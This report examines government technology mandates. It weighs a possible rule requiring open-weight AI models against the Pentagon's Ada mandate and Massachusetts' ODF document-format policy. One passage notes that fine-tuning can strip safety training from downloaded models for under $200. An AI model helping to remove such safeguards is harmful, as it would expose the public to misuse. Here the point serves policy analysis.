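# Government technology mandates: their track record, and what a rule requiring open-weight AI models would face

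## What is a government technology mandate, and what would an open-weight one require?

A government technology mandate is a rule requiring government bodies to use, buy or produce a particular technology. Governments have imposed such rules for programming languages, document formats, network protocols, encryption methods and software licences, usually to save money, keep systems compatible or avoid depending on a single supplier. A government could likewise order its agencies to run only AI models that they can download.

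Under this order, a tax agency whose staff use a chat service that runs on a company's computers would have to stop paying for the service, download a model, find machines powerful enough to run it and hire people to maintain it. It could choose only among the models that developers have released. Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency already works in roughly this way, though no law requires it. INSAIT, the AI institute at Sofia University that built the agency's system, reports that the system works only with downloadable models, answers questions about tax and social security law, and is due to reach daily use by more than 7,000 employees. INSAIT also rates the system as competitive with paid products for the agency's tasks, but it is judging its own work. Whether a government should order every agency to do the same depends on whether the order would improve oversight of the state's AI and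 whether it would tie the state to weaker or less safe systems.

### Three forms of rule

Mandates differ most in how they treat exceptions. A *strict mandate* allows none, or almost none. For example, every ministry must save its documents in format X. A *default mandate* lets an agency depart from the rule if it justifies the exception or obtains a *waiver*, formal permission for one project or body. For example, every ministry must save its documents in format X unless a central office approves another. A *functional requirement* specifies what a product must allow but leaves the choice of product open. For example, a ministry may buy any word processor that can export files in a format rival programs can open.

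An *open-weight mandate*, a rule that government bodies use downloadable models, could take the strict or the default form. The strict form would bar the tax agency from using any model that the developer keeps private. Under the default form, an official who wanted a private model would have to justify it. A functional requirement might instead be that auditors can examine the model, that the agency can export its data, and that the model does not change without the agency's consent. A company could meet those terms without publishing its model, for instance by installing a copy on the agency's own servers.

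Ukraine's policy comes close to this last type. *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026) quotes Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at the country's digital ministry, as saying that Ukraine would favour systems it can run on its own infrastructure, whatever their country of origin. A vendor that supplies its model on those terms faces no restrictions. The policy is a preference, though, and the assistant in Ukraine's government app still runs on Gemini, a Google model available only as a remote service. Officials strip personal data from the queries first, and Kyslyi calls the arrangement "interim", but a strict mandate would have ruled it out.

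Encouraging the use of a technology is not a mandate. The Dutch government aims to promote open-source or European models in public bodies, according to Digital Government's *Exploration of open and European language models in government* (2026). This leaves each body free to choose something else.

A mandate on the government's own purchases also differs from regulation of the market. *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 US government report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists bans on the wide distribution of models, export controls and licensing requirements as ways to regulate, and subsidies and procurement rules as ways to promote. A ban on publishing models binds every developer in the country, while a purchasing rule binds agencies and affects only the companies that want to sell to them. The US General Services Administration, which buys on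 behalf of federal agencies, took the purchasing route in 2026. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the agency's new contract language for AI would apply from October 19, with some changes that industry groups had requested. Rules like this can still move a whole market, depending on how large a customer the government is and how much buyers gain from matching one another's choices.

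### Lock-in and network effects

Suppose twenty ministries exchange files every day and all use one word processor, whose format only its maker fully understands. Each ministry benefits from the others' use of the program because every file opens properly. Economists call this a *network effect*. When a better and cheaper program appears, a ministry that switches alone must convert its archive, retrain its staff and put up with scrambled tables whenever it trades files with the other nineteen. If those costs exceed the savings, the ministry keeps the old program even though a better one exists, a situation called *lock-in*.

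If all twenty ministries had switched together, they would have avoided the cost of scrambled tables, and the switch might have been worthwhile. This is the classic economic case for a mandate, since a government can move everyone at once. The same reasoning is also an argument against a mandate, because once all twenty ministries have converted to the required format, they face the same barrier to switching to a better one.

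Network effects are probably weaker for AI models than for document formats, because a letter drafted with one model opens on any computer, so one ministry gains little when another picks the same model. The case for moving everyone at once is therefore probably weaker too. Lock-in is the more serious concern, because an agency builds software around a model, refines its instructions for that model and tests its procedures against the results. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments, quotes two specialists, Sieker and Hirv, who recall from earlier digital services that "it's really hard to get out" of such arrangements. It says lock-in has not yet fully set in for AI, but each round of purchasing leaves less room for a different choice. Kyslyi, by contrast, told Reuters that a model is "essentially a commodity", which implies that an agency can swap one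 for another so long as it controls the machines. If he is right, a rule about where the software runs would provide much of the benefit of an open-weight mandate.

### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

The AI systems at issue here are mostly language models, the technology behind chat assistants. A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. Developers produce the weights through training, in which computers process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model predicts that text well. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, an auditor cannot simply look up a tax rule in them, as they could in the code of an ordinary program.

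The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale from full secrecy to full publication. Some developers offer only a remote service, some let customers adapt a model that stays on the developer's servers, some publish the weights alone, and a few publish the weights with the data and code.

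A company can cut off access to a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (July 2026) describes how US government restrictions on top systems from Anthropic and OpenAI drew new interest to downloadable models. Kyslyi said the US order to Anthropic had reinforced Ukraine's policy.

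*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. INSAIT made its Bulgarian model, BgGPT, from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 series, and Ukraine is developing a national model from Gemma with the telecoms company Kyivstar. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's *safeguards*, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers of leading closed models combine safety training with automatic classifiers that screen content and with enforcement of their terms of use. A company runs its classifiers and enforces its terms on its own servers, so neither comes with the weights. Any safety training in the weights is easy to undo, and *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) puts the cost for a determined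 bad actor at less than $200. A tax agency has no reason to remove safeguards, but if it runs its own copy, it takes on the filtering, monitoring and updating that a closed supplier would have done.

### What a published model leaves out

Most developers of "open" models provide less than the word implies. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how developers had trained the model. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 adequately reported the size of the training data, but only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it. None gave access to the training code or supplied enough for an outsider to reproduce the data. The open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, compared with 16.07 for the 14 releases classed as open-source or reproducible. Some of that gap arises because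 access to code and data helped determine how releases were classified, so the low average for open-weight releases is more informative than the gap.

Developers may also disclose less about a new version of a model than about the last one. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, Islam and Zaman found that the disclosure score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's Llama models went from 10 to 6 and then back up to 8. An agency that approves a model for its good documentation therefore cannot count on its successor being as well documented. Models with disclosed training data also fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

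One exception is the Swiss model family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose developers published the weights and training code and identified every training dataset, all of which are public. Conversely, the company Writer has not released its weights but scored highly on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers on the information they make public.

An open-weight mandate would therefore have to define the term itself. *Open and European language models* (2026), written by the Dutch research organisation TNO for the interior ministry, notes that "open" has no universally accepted definition in AI and that providers largely classify their own models. Nobel and colleagues point out that the licence for Llama 3.2 prohibited certain uses and excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The rule would have to specify whether a model with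 such conditions counts as open, and who checks.

### A standard, a program and a set of weights

Older mandates covered several kinds of technology, none of which closely resembles an open-weight model. An *open standard* is a published specification that any supplier may implement, such as one describing a document format. If one supplier disappoints, the agency can buy from another and keep its files. *Open-source software* is software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute. The agency receives a particular program, along with what a competent programmer needs to repair it. Developers who dislike the program's direction can start a *fork*, a version developed independently. Nobel and colleagues cite Apple, which built Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from existing open-source code.

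An open-weight model is one supplier's finished product. Training compresses text into a much smaller set of numbers, called weights, and loses information, so nobody can reconstruct the data from the weights. Outsiders can fine-tune the model but can't retrain it from scratch, which Nobel and colleagues say makes a true fork impossible. For example, they say no engineer outside Meta, however skilled, could have turned Llama 2's weights into a rival to Llama 3.

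| What the rule covers | What outsiders receive | What another supplier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Open standard | A written specification | Build a competing product that handles the same files or connections |
| Open-source software | A program with its source code | Repair the program, or carry it on if the original developers stop |
| Open-weight model | Trained weights, usually without the data or training code | Run and fine-tune the model, but not rebuild it |
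| Fully open model | Weights, training code and data | Repeat the training, given enough money and computers |

Nobel and colleagues may understate how far fine-tuning can go, since Bulgaria and Ukraine have both chosen it to build national models. But fine-tuning still leaves them dependent on the original developer. INSAIT thanks Google for the cloud credits it needed to train Bulgaria's BgGPT, and Google will decide whether there is a better Gemma to start from next time. Publishing the training data would not end this dependence, because the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

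An agency can replace one open-weight model with another developer's. That is real competition, but it depends on developers continuing to release good models, and they may not. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China was considering curbs on its top models, which dominated the open-source market. An agency would keep the copies it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated. Open weights also do not guarantee an easy switch. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) treats common standards for moving between models as an attribute of openness separate from open code, open licences and information about data and weights. A government that wanted easy switching would have to require those standards as well.

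### Four tests, and a missing comparison

Four questions make it possible to judge rules as different as a programming-language order and an open-weight mandate.

1. Did agencies comply? An order with hundreds of waivers may have changed little, and staff can keep using a forbidden chatbot on their own phones.
2. Did the rule achieve its stated purpose? Every ministry might adopt an open document format and still buy all its software from the same company. An open-weight mandate might free an agency from the risk of a sudden cut-off and tell the public nothing about the model's training data.
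3. What did it cost? Conversion, hardware and training belong on the bill, and so does the work that goes worse because the required technology trails the alternatives.
4. What side effects followed? A rule may nurture new suppliers, or it may replace one dependence with another. Sieker regards Chinese models as the only leading open ones on which European administrations can rely, and calls that "not necessarily an ideal situation".

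Each answer depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. If Bulgaria ordered its tax agency tomorrow to use open-weight models, compliance would be perfect, but the order would have changed nothing because the agency already uses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models has narrowed since January 2025. An agency under an open-weight mandate during that time would have seen its tools improve quickly, and its minister might have credited the rule for progress that would have happened anyway.

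Governments also tend to issue a mandate when a technology is already gaining ground, which makes the rule look more effective than it was, or when a problem has become severe, which makes it look less effective. Some effects don't show up in usage figures. For example, a supplier that fears losing the government's business may cut its prices, so the agency saves money without switching.

The best available evidence of a mandate's effect usually comes from similar organisations it did not cover, from the plans agencies had made before it, and from what agencies did after a government dropped it. If agencies abandon the technology at once, the mandate probably kept it in use. If they keep it, the evidence is weaker, because they may like the technology or may find it too expensive to replace.

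## What happened when the Pentagon required the Ada programming language?

The US Department of Defense commissioned the Ada programming language in the 1970s, ordered its programmers to use it in the 1980s and made it optional in 1997. The rule is better documented than most technology mandates. Congress's auditors examined it while it was in force, and in 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, studied whether the department should keep it.

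### Hundreds of languages, and a competition to replace them

In the early 1970s the Army, Navy and Air Force each had programming languages of their own, and some contractors used one that existed only for a single project. Nobody made a thorough count. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) repeats a widely cited estimate of at least 450 languages and dialects. GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense’s Implementation of Ada* (1989) puts the figure at more than 300. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

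Every language needs its own trained programmers and *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. The department used so many languages that building good tools for each was uneconomical, and often only the company that had built a system could maintain it. The cost of the department's computer systems rose 51% between 1968 and 1973, while hardware became much cheaper. Officials blamed software, though part of the increase may have come from buying systems that did more.

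A 1976 Pentagon directive required programmes to use an approved language unless they could show that another would cost less. Officials then found that no existing language met their needs for *embedded* computers, which are built into larger systems such as missiles. Software for these computers took more than half of the department's software spending. The Institute for Defense Analyses drafted requirements for a new language, and experts from the armed forces, industry and universities revised them. In 1977 the department hired four companies to produce competing designs, and after asking for comments it kept two. In 1979 it chose the design by Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull and named the language after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. GAO (1983) reported an estimate that one standard language could save $1.5 billion a year.

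### What the language offered

Ichbiah's team designed Ada to expose a programmer's mistakes early, preferably before the program ran. Under *strong typing*, a programmer can declare altitudes and speeds to be different kinds of number, and the compiler then rejects code that adds one to the other. *Packages* divide a program into parts that reveal only what other parts need, so two teams can agree on how their parts will connect and have the compiler check the connection before either team has finished. Ada also has built-in *concurrency*, which lets a program run several tasks at once and stop them from corrupting shared data. C, its main rival, relied on other software for this.

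Ada also checks array bounds. If a radar program stores the distances of up to ten aircraft in a table with positions 0 to 9, and an eleventh aircraft appears, the check catches the attempt to use position 10.

```
C:     int distance[10];
       distance[i] = 42;

Ada:   Distance : array (0 .. 9) of Integer;
       Distance (I) := 42;
```

The C program writes 42 into the memory after the table, possibly overwriting something important, and keeps running. The Ada program compares `I` with the limits of the table, does not store the number, and raises an error. The programmer can write a routine to handle that error, for example by dropping the most distant aircraft and alerting the operator. These checks make Ada compilers larger and more expensive than C compilers, which mattered a good deal in the 1980s.

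### The orders of 1983, 1987 and 1991

In June 1983 Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, ordered that Ada become the single common language for "mission-critical" software. The order took effect in January 1984 for programmes entering advanced development and six months later for those entering full-scale development.

The first Ada compilers were large, slow, unreliable and expensive, and production-quality ones took several years to arrive. The services tried to produce their own tools. According to GAO, the Army spent about $32.6 million on a set of Ada tools and ended the project in 1986. The Air Force planned a full programming environment but ran over budget and finished only the compiler, for about $11.8 million. The Navy expected to spend $79.7 million adapting the Army's tools to its own custom-built computers. It had no Ada tools for those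 computers until late 1988, so it did not ask managers of programmes that used them to obtain waivers from the Ada requirement.

In 1987 the Department of Defense replaced DeLauer's order with two directives. *Use of Ada in Weapon Systems* covered computers inside weapons. The broader *Computer Programming Language Policy* required Ada for weapons, intelligence, and command and control. For everything else, a project could use another approved language if that would cost less over the life of the system, but C was not on the approved list. An application for a waiver had to include an analysis of lifetime cost and risk, and each waiver covered one system or subsystem. Commercial software needed no waiver as long as the department did not modify or maintain it, and the directive ranked off-the-shelf products ahead of Ada. On paper, the policy made Ada the default and allowed sensible exceptions.

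Congress then wrote the Ada requirement into law. The Navy had read the Pentagon's policy as applying only to weapons, and congressional committees thought that too many systems in other languages were delaying the savings expected from Ada. GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991) quotes the clause that Congress added to the 1991 appropriations act. After June 1, 1991, "where cost effective", the department had to write all its software in Ada unless a designated official granted an exemption. The Navy then extended its rule to information systems. Army and Air Force officials decided that their existing policies already met the law and issued no new ones. The services still disagreed about waivers. One policy required a waiver for any code in another language, while another required one only when such code exceeded a set share of the program.

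### Why few projects asked for a waiver

Between 1984 and 1987 the Air Force received five waiver requests for major programmes and approved all of them, while the Army approved four of ten. The Navy received 43 waiver requests for software on commercial computers from 1985 to 1987, and by July 1988 had approved 23 and denied two. The National Research Council committee learned that the three services together had granted only 31 waivers since 1992.

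These low numbers did not mean that projects were following the rule. In 1994 Ada made up 33% of the department's mission-critical code in conventional general-purpose languages, while C made up 22% and C++ 3%, although the department had not approved C. Some of this code was older than the rule or belonged to suppliers who maintained it themselves, but the committee concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process.

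Requests for waivers from the Ada requirement went to officials near the top of each service or of the Pentagon. Many managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them, even though officials approved most requests. Some therefore used Ada where it made little sense. Projects passed up good tools for building screens and menus because the tools did not produce Ada code. The policy also treated a whole system as one unit. A project with new flight software, an existing simulator in C and a mixture of old test programs had an incentive either to write everything in Ada or to seek a waiver for everything, even though the best choice was to use Ada only for the flight software.

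The committee judged that the officials who granted waivers could handle the few requests they received, but lacked the expertise to assess the number they would have received if stricter policing had brought full compliance.

The department ended up with fewer languages, an original aim. It is hard to say how much of the decline came from the rule, because C had spread without approval and the whole computer industry was settling on fewer types of machine and fewer languages. Meanwhile, commercial developers had produced a new generation of more than 100 specialised languages by the mid-1990s, and the department was using those too.

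### The evidence on cost and defects

In 1989 GAO could not find any defence project designed to measure Ada's long-term savings, and the Pentagon did not have a complete list of its Ada projects. GAO counted about $201 million spent through 1988 on three offices that promoted Ada or better software methods, and about $190 million on studies, demonstrations and tools, with some overlap between the two sums. It recommended that the Pentagon collect data on whether Ada was achieving its goals.

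Seven years later the National Research Council committee still had to rely on what companies, consultants and NASA had gathered for their own purposes. Its comparison looked like this:

| Type of software | Cost | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | Ada $6.60 per line, C $10.50 | Ada 0.10 per 1,000 lines, C 0.68 |
| NASA flight dynamics | Ada 40% cheaper than Fortran | Ada 2.1 per 1,000 lines, Fortran 4.8 |
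| Military information systems | Ada $30 per line, C and C++ $25 | Ada 3.0 per 1,000 lines, C 6.0, C++ 4.0 |
| Embedded weapon systems | Ada $150 per line, C $175 | Ada 0.3 per 1,000 lines, C 0.8, C++ 0.6 |
| Telecommunications | Ada $1,760 per function point, C $2,966, C++ $1,180 | Ada 0.17 per function point, C 0.29, C++ 0.14 |

A *function point* measures how much a program does, regardless of how many lines it takes. Cost per line can mislead because a line of code does more in some languages than in others. Function points do not fully solve this problem, since the number of C++ lines needed for one function point varied more than sixfold.

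The first row comes from the most careful comparison, a 1995 study by Stephen Zeigler of a project with more than a million lines of code. Zeigler found that Ada needed about 16% more lines than C for the same feature. After he corrected for this, C still cost 1.37 times as much as Ada and had 5.9 times as many defects. He also checked whether harder tasks or weaker programmers could explain the gap and argued that they did not. But the study covered one stable, highly experienced team writing compilers, and the committee called the result suggestive for other kinds of work.

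NASA's experience supports Ada less clearly. Its engineers first found that Ada projects were much cheaper because teams could reuse code. They then reused Fortran code in the same way and made comparable gains, which suggests that much of the saving came from reuse rather than from Ada. A later NASA analysis still found development costs 40% lower with Ada, and Ada's defect rate stayed below half of Fortran's.

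The remaining rows deserve less weight. The military figures came from the private database of Donald Reifer, a consultant and former director of the Pentagon's Ada office, and outsiders could not check them. The telecommunications figures, in which C++ beat Ada on both measures, were also proprietary. Boeing, which used Ada for 70% of the new code on its 777 airliner, found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems.

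The committee concluded that the evidence supported Ada on reliability but was not strong enough to show that Ada cost less. Zeigler and NASA had both found that other factors, such as design, testing and code review, mattered more than the choice of language. Ada's supporters had collected a good deal of data on Ada, but nobody had collected comparable data on the department's use of C. Companies also counted lines and defects by different rules, and perhaps only the successful projects reported anything.

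The committee therefore based its policy advice on these figures combined with technical comparisons, anecdotes and its members' judgement. Two members came from companies that sold Ada products, which is a reason for some caution about the committee's more favourable findings about Ada.

### Why industry and universities did not follow

The department had hoped that Ada would spread well beyond defence. If it had, commercial demand would have paid for better compilers, and universities would have supplied the programmers. But by the mid-1990s Ada accounted for about 2% of US computer applications. The National Research Council committee found that fewer than 3% of the references to programming languages and tools in two large newspapers' job advertisements were to Ada, compared with more than 23% each for C and C++.

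Timing is part of the explanation. C compilers were easier to build and sold in larger numbers, so they were usually the first to appear for a new processor, while Ada compilers were often the last. Many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, when its tools were at their worst, and committed to another language. They were unwilling to reconsider Ada after the tools improved and the department paid for a revised language, Ada 95. Early versions were also designed for programs that controlled the whole machine. That suited a missile, but on an ordinary computer it made it hard to work with the operating system and other companies' software.

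C++ and Java spread through enthusiasts in universities and research laboratories, who had cheap compilers and plenty of textbooks. Ada's publicity was military, export controls applied to its technology for a time, and people outside defence found compilers hard to obtain. A 1996 survey of more than 2,300 colleges with computer science courses found only 285 that taught any Ada. Six of the 53 leading American graduate programmes taught it. Until shortly before the study, even the military academies taught programming in other languages.

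Programmers also responded to the job market. Those who expected defence cuts had good reason to learn C++ or Java, because few civilian employers wanted Ada. Xerox continued to write most of its embedded software in C and C++, even though it had compared Ada with C++ and two other languages for that work and judged Ada the best on features and cost. The committee thought that the programmers, tools and ready-made components already available for C and C++ probably mattered more to many firms than a technical comparison. This was a network effect, and by the 1990s the department was too small a part of the software market to reverse it.

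Pentagon grants and a free compiler helped raise the number of institutions teaching Ada by 47% in under three years. But the committee saw virtually no chance that Ada would lead the commercial market, except in niches such as aviation.

### Keep it for warfighting and pay for it, or drop it

The National Research Council committee recommended that the department require Ada only for warfighting software, such as weapon control, electronic warfare and battle management. Little commercial software existed in that field, reliability was critical, and the department already owned about 50 million lines of working Ada code. The committee thought finance, logistics, medicine and office systems should be free to use whatever suited them. Nextgov/FCW's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996) quotes the committee's chairman, Barry Boehm, as saying that many support systems work best by "gluing"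 commercial products together, and that Ada gave no advantage there.

The committee proposed requiring Ada for a part of a system only if that part was critical or longer than 10,000 lines, the department directed its maintenance, and no better ready-made product or cheaper language existed. Up to 5% of the code could be in another language. A review of the whole engineering plan would replace the separate waiver process, and lower-ranking officials instead of top officials would handle approval for most systems.

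The department had planned to cut its support for Ada from $10 million in 1994 to nothing in 1998, assuming that the language was mature and the market would maintain it. The committee disagreed and advised the department either to spend about $15 million a year on Ada or to drop the requirement entirely. Under its plan, $8 million of that would go to tools for critical software, $1.5 million to university courses, and the rest to the language standard, links to commercial products and a central support office.

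To justify the sum, the committee assumed that programmers would change 8% of the 50 million lines each year at $40 a line, which comes to $160 million. It then assumed that better tools and more experienced staff would each cut the cost by 8%:

$160 million × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ $135 million

The $25 million saving exceeds the $15 million cost. The committee chose low values for the cost and volume of changes, but the result depends heavily on the two 8% cuts. If each were 4%, the saving on maintenance would be about $12.5 million, which alone would not cover the investment.

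A government that required open-weight models would face a similar bill, because somebody has to keep producing good ones.

Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense who had requested the study, at first welcomed the advice to keep Ada for warfighting, though he wanted a better definition of "warfighting". By February 1997 he had changed his mind. In *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)*, Harbaugh (1997) posted emails in Paige's name to an online forum but could not vouch for them. In them, Paige accepted every recommendation except the warfighting mandate and backed the $15 million. The trade journalist John Keller soon confirmed the main point with a Pentagon spokeswoman, who said that Paige wanted to remove the source of resentment and keep Ada as the preferred language for weapons.

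On April 29, 1997, Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, ended the requirement for all software. Projects were to choose a language on engineering grounds, with Ada as one of the candidates, and no longer needed a waiver to choose another. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, a clarification from Paige's office, confirmed that the memo overrode the 1987 directive. (The separate directive on weapons had lapsed in 1991, when a general acquisition rule replaced it.)

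| Recommendation | What the department did |
|---|---|
| Stop requiring Ada for finance, logistics and similar software | Adopted in 1997 |
| Judge the language as part of the wider engineering plan | Adopted in outline, with documented reasons and possible review |
| Keep requiring Ada for warfighting software | Rejected |
| Spend about $15 million a year, or drop the requirement | Dropped the requirement and requested no money for 1998 |

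Ada also lost its status as the preferred language. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported that the Pentagon was closing the office that had promoted Ada since 1980 and handing much of its work to a consortium of Ada vendors. Anthony Valletta, a senior defence official, said the new policy put all languages "on equal footing".

### Was the enforcement at fault, rather than the language?

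Ada's defenders argued that the department had chosen a good language and then failed to back it. Ralph Crafts, an executive at an Ada vendor, told Keller that repeal would change little because the Pentagon had never enforced the rule. The waiver figures largely support him, as does a story from Robert Dewar, whose company, Ada Core Technologies, sold Ada compilers. In the forum thread that Harbaugh started, Dewar described a project whose programmers wanted to keep using Ada, but whose general insisted on converting the code to C++.

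The evidence on reliability also supports the defenders, at least for weapons. But tougher enforcement would also have applied to payroll and logistics, where the committee found that the rule had often been counterproductive even in its weak form. It would not have reduced engineers' resentment either. Dewar himself thought that an absolute mandate bred antagonism, and that limiting it to warfighting would suggest Ada was unsuitable for anything else. He wanted the department to give Ada a real preference, for example by favouring hardware that came with a good Ada compiler. Dave Wood, who worked for another vendor, proposed giving contractors who offered Ada a 20% advantage when the department compared bids. He argued that the department should be willing to pay for Ada if it truly believed that Ada saved money.

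The complaint about funding is harder to judge. The Pentagon spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Ada, but it ordered programmers to use the language before good compilers existed. The free compiler that later made Ada easier to adopt arrived after many firms had chosen C or C++. Spending more on compilers before 1983 and issuing the order later would probably have helped Ada more than policing waivers more strictly.

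Paige had predicted that Ada would compete better without the mandate, which ended in 1997. By mid-1998, according to Route Fifty, the department was increasingly turning to C and C++ because they were cheaper. The F-22 fighter had been a prominent Ada project, but Lockheed Martin's 2005 coding rules for the later F-35 were for C++. The mandate had probably kept Ada in some projects that would otherwise have dropped it. However, the department withdrew its Ada funding at almost the same time as it ended the mandate, so nobody can say which mattered more.

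### Ada today, and the advice on memory-safe languages

Ada remains in use mainly where a software failure could kill people, as in aircraft, air traffic control and weapons, and much of that use goes back to systems designed decades ago. SPARK, a restricted version of Ada, lets tools prove mathematically that a program is free of certain errors, including the one in the radar example. The chipmaker Nvidia began moving some of its security-critical code to SPARK in the late 2010s, without a government order. CIE's *New VDC Strategy Research Finds Memory-Safe Languages Cut Costs* (2026) reports a survey in which more than 500 people who make decisions about embedded software ranked Ada, SPARK and Rust as the leading languages for safety and security. The article is an advertorial, and the ranking reflects the languages' reputation, not how widely they are used.

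The US government still worries about this kind of error, but it now recommends safer languages instead of requiring one. A *memory-safe* language prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory meant for it. Rust, Java and Go qualify, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has also listed Ada. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI updated their guidance on bad security practices for companies whose products serve critical infrastructure. They asked companies with existing products in languages such as C and C++ to publish a *memory-safety roadmap* by January 1, 2026, explaining how they will remove these errors, starting with the most exposed code. In June 2025 the NSA and CISA urged developers to adopt memory-safe languages, especially for new software, and acknowledged that rewriting everything would be impractical.

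The guidance is voluntary for federal agencies and their suppliers. It also avoids two of Ada's problems. Developers can choose among several languages, most of which already have large commercial followings, and a company can keep its old code while it replaces the riskiest parts. The Ada rule required one language that the market had not adopted, and for years the department lacked good tools for it.

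The weakness of the newer approach is that a company can ignore it, or publish a roadmap and do little else. CISA's wider Secure by Design campaign also relied on persuasion, asking software companies to sign a voluntary pledge to build safer products. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign and are now continuing the work outside government. The number of signatures doesn't show how much unsafe code those companies have replaced.

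## Did rules on office-document formats free governments from one supplier?

The classic case for a mandate should be strongest for office documents, because officials exchange them all day. Massachusetts, the United Kingdom and Germany all adopted rules favouring an open document format, partly to weaken Microsoft's dominance in office software. Microsoft responded by submitting its own format to a standards body and later by adding support for the rival format to its programs. There is much less evidence that the rules led officials to stop using Microsoft's programs, and agencies could usually comply without switching.

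### What a document format does

A document format is the set of conventions a program uses to store a text, spreadsheet or presentation in a file. The file mixes words with instructions about headings, margins and tables, and a program must know the conventions to turn these into a page. Vignoli (2026), in *Why ODF is the only document format compatible with digital sovereignty*, notes that bullet points and tables therefore often shift when someone opens a file in a different program. He writes for The Document Foundation, the organisation behind the LibreOffice office suite, so he has an interest in the debate, but this point is uncontroversial.

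The two formats at the centre of the dispute are *OpenDocument* (ODF) and Microsoft's *Office Open XML* (OOXML), which most people know from file names ending in .docx, .xlsx and .pptx. Here is how each stores the sentence "The fee is 40 euros", with the amount in bold:

```
ODF:    <text:p>The fee is
        <text:span text:style-name="T1">40 euros</text:span></text:p>

OOXML:  <w:p><w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">The fee is </w:t></w:r>
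        <w:r><w:rPr><w:b/></w:rPr><w:t>40 euros</w:t></w:r></w:p>
```

The ODF file refers to a style called T1, which another part of the file defines as bold. The OOXML file marks the words as bold directly. A converter can easily translate one into the other, but features that the two formats define differently, such as complicated numbering or table layouts, are harder to convert.

Anyone can now read the specifications of both formats and write a program that opens the files. Microsoft's older .doc format stored documents as binary data, and the company did not freely publish the full specification until 2008. Until then, rival developers had to work out the format by studying files, and their programs made mistakes. An agency with 200,000 permits in .doc format that wanted to leave Microsoft Word therefore had to convert the permits and check the results, or risk misreading them.

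This matters more to governments than to most customers because they must keep some records permanently. Updegrove (2005) notes in *Massachusetts and OpenDocument* that hardware and software changes had already forced several difficult and expensive conversions during the short history of office computing.

ODF grew out of StarOffice, an office suite that a German company began developing in 1994. Sun Microsystems bought the code in 1999 for $73.5 million and gave most of it to an open-source project, OpenOffice.org. In December 2002 OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, set up a committee to turn the project's file format into one that any program could use. Its first members included Boeing, Sony, the National Archive of Australia and the Society of Biblical Literature. OASIS approved the standard in May 2005.

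### Massachusetts chooses ODF

In January 2004 the Information Technology Division of Massachusetts, which controls technology purchasing for the state's executive agencies, adopted a policy favouring open standards. It defined these as publicly available specifications developed by an open community and approved by a standards body. A year later Eric Kriss, the secretary of administration and finance, extended the idea to file formats. He asked whether people would be able to read the state's records in a hundred years.

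Kriss's test was looser than the 2004 definition. It allowed a format that one company controlled, if the company documented it fully and let anyone use it permanently for free. Kriss expected some of Microsoft's formats to qualify once the company changed its licence. Alan Yates, a Microsoft manager, believed that the state later confirmed this.

On August 29, 2005, Massachusetts published a draft policy that left out Microsoft's formats and allowed only eleven days for comments. The final policy, adopted on September 21, required executive agencies to save new documents as ODF or PDF from January 1, 2007. According to Updegrove, whose law firm represented OASIS, no other government had imposed such a rule.

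The rule required less than either side implied. Agencies did not have to convert old documents, and the rule did not apply to cities or schools. Staff could keep using Microsoft Office as long as they converted their files. Updegrove worried that agencies would work in one format and archive in another while still paying for Microsoft licences. In that case, the policy would have protected the archives but done little to change the supplier.

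The state also struggled to explain why it accepted PDF, which Adobe controlled, but rejected Microsoft's format. Officials said Adobe's licence was more open. Updegrove found this too vague to help Microsoft fix the problem or to guide other governments. He suspected the motive was practical, since several programs could replace most of what Microsoft Office did, but PDF had no alternative that was more open.

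Of the 157 comments the state received, 97 supported the policy and 46 opposed it. Every large company that commented except Microsoft was in favour, though some, including Sun and IBM, sold competing office software. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group opposed to the rule, argued that standards committees work more slowly than companies. It also predicted that suppliers would add private extensions to ODF, and asked what Massachusetts would do if it needed a feature and OASIS refused to add it. The last objection is weak, because a state that depends on Microsoft's format has no vote on its features. The worry about extensions is more serious, since files that use them may open correctly in only one program.

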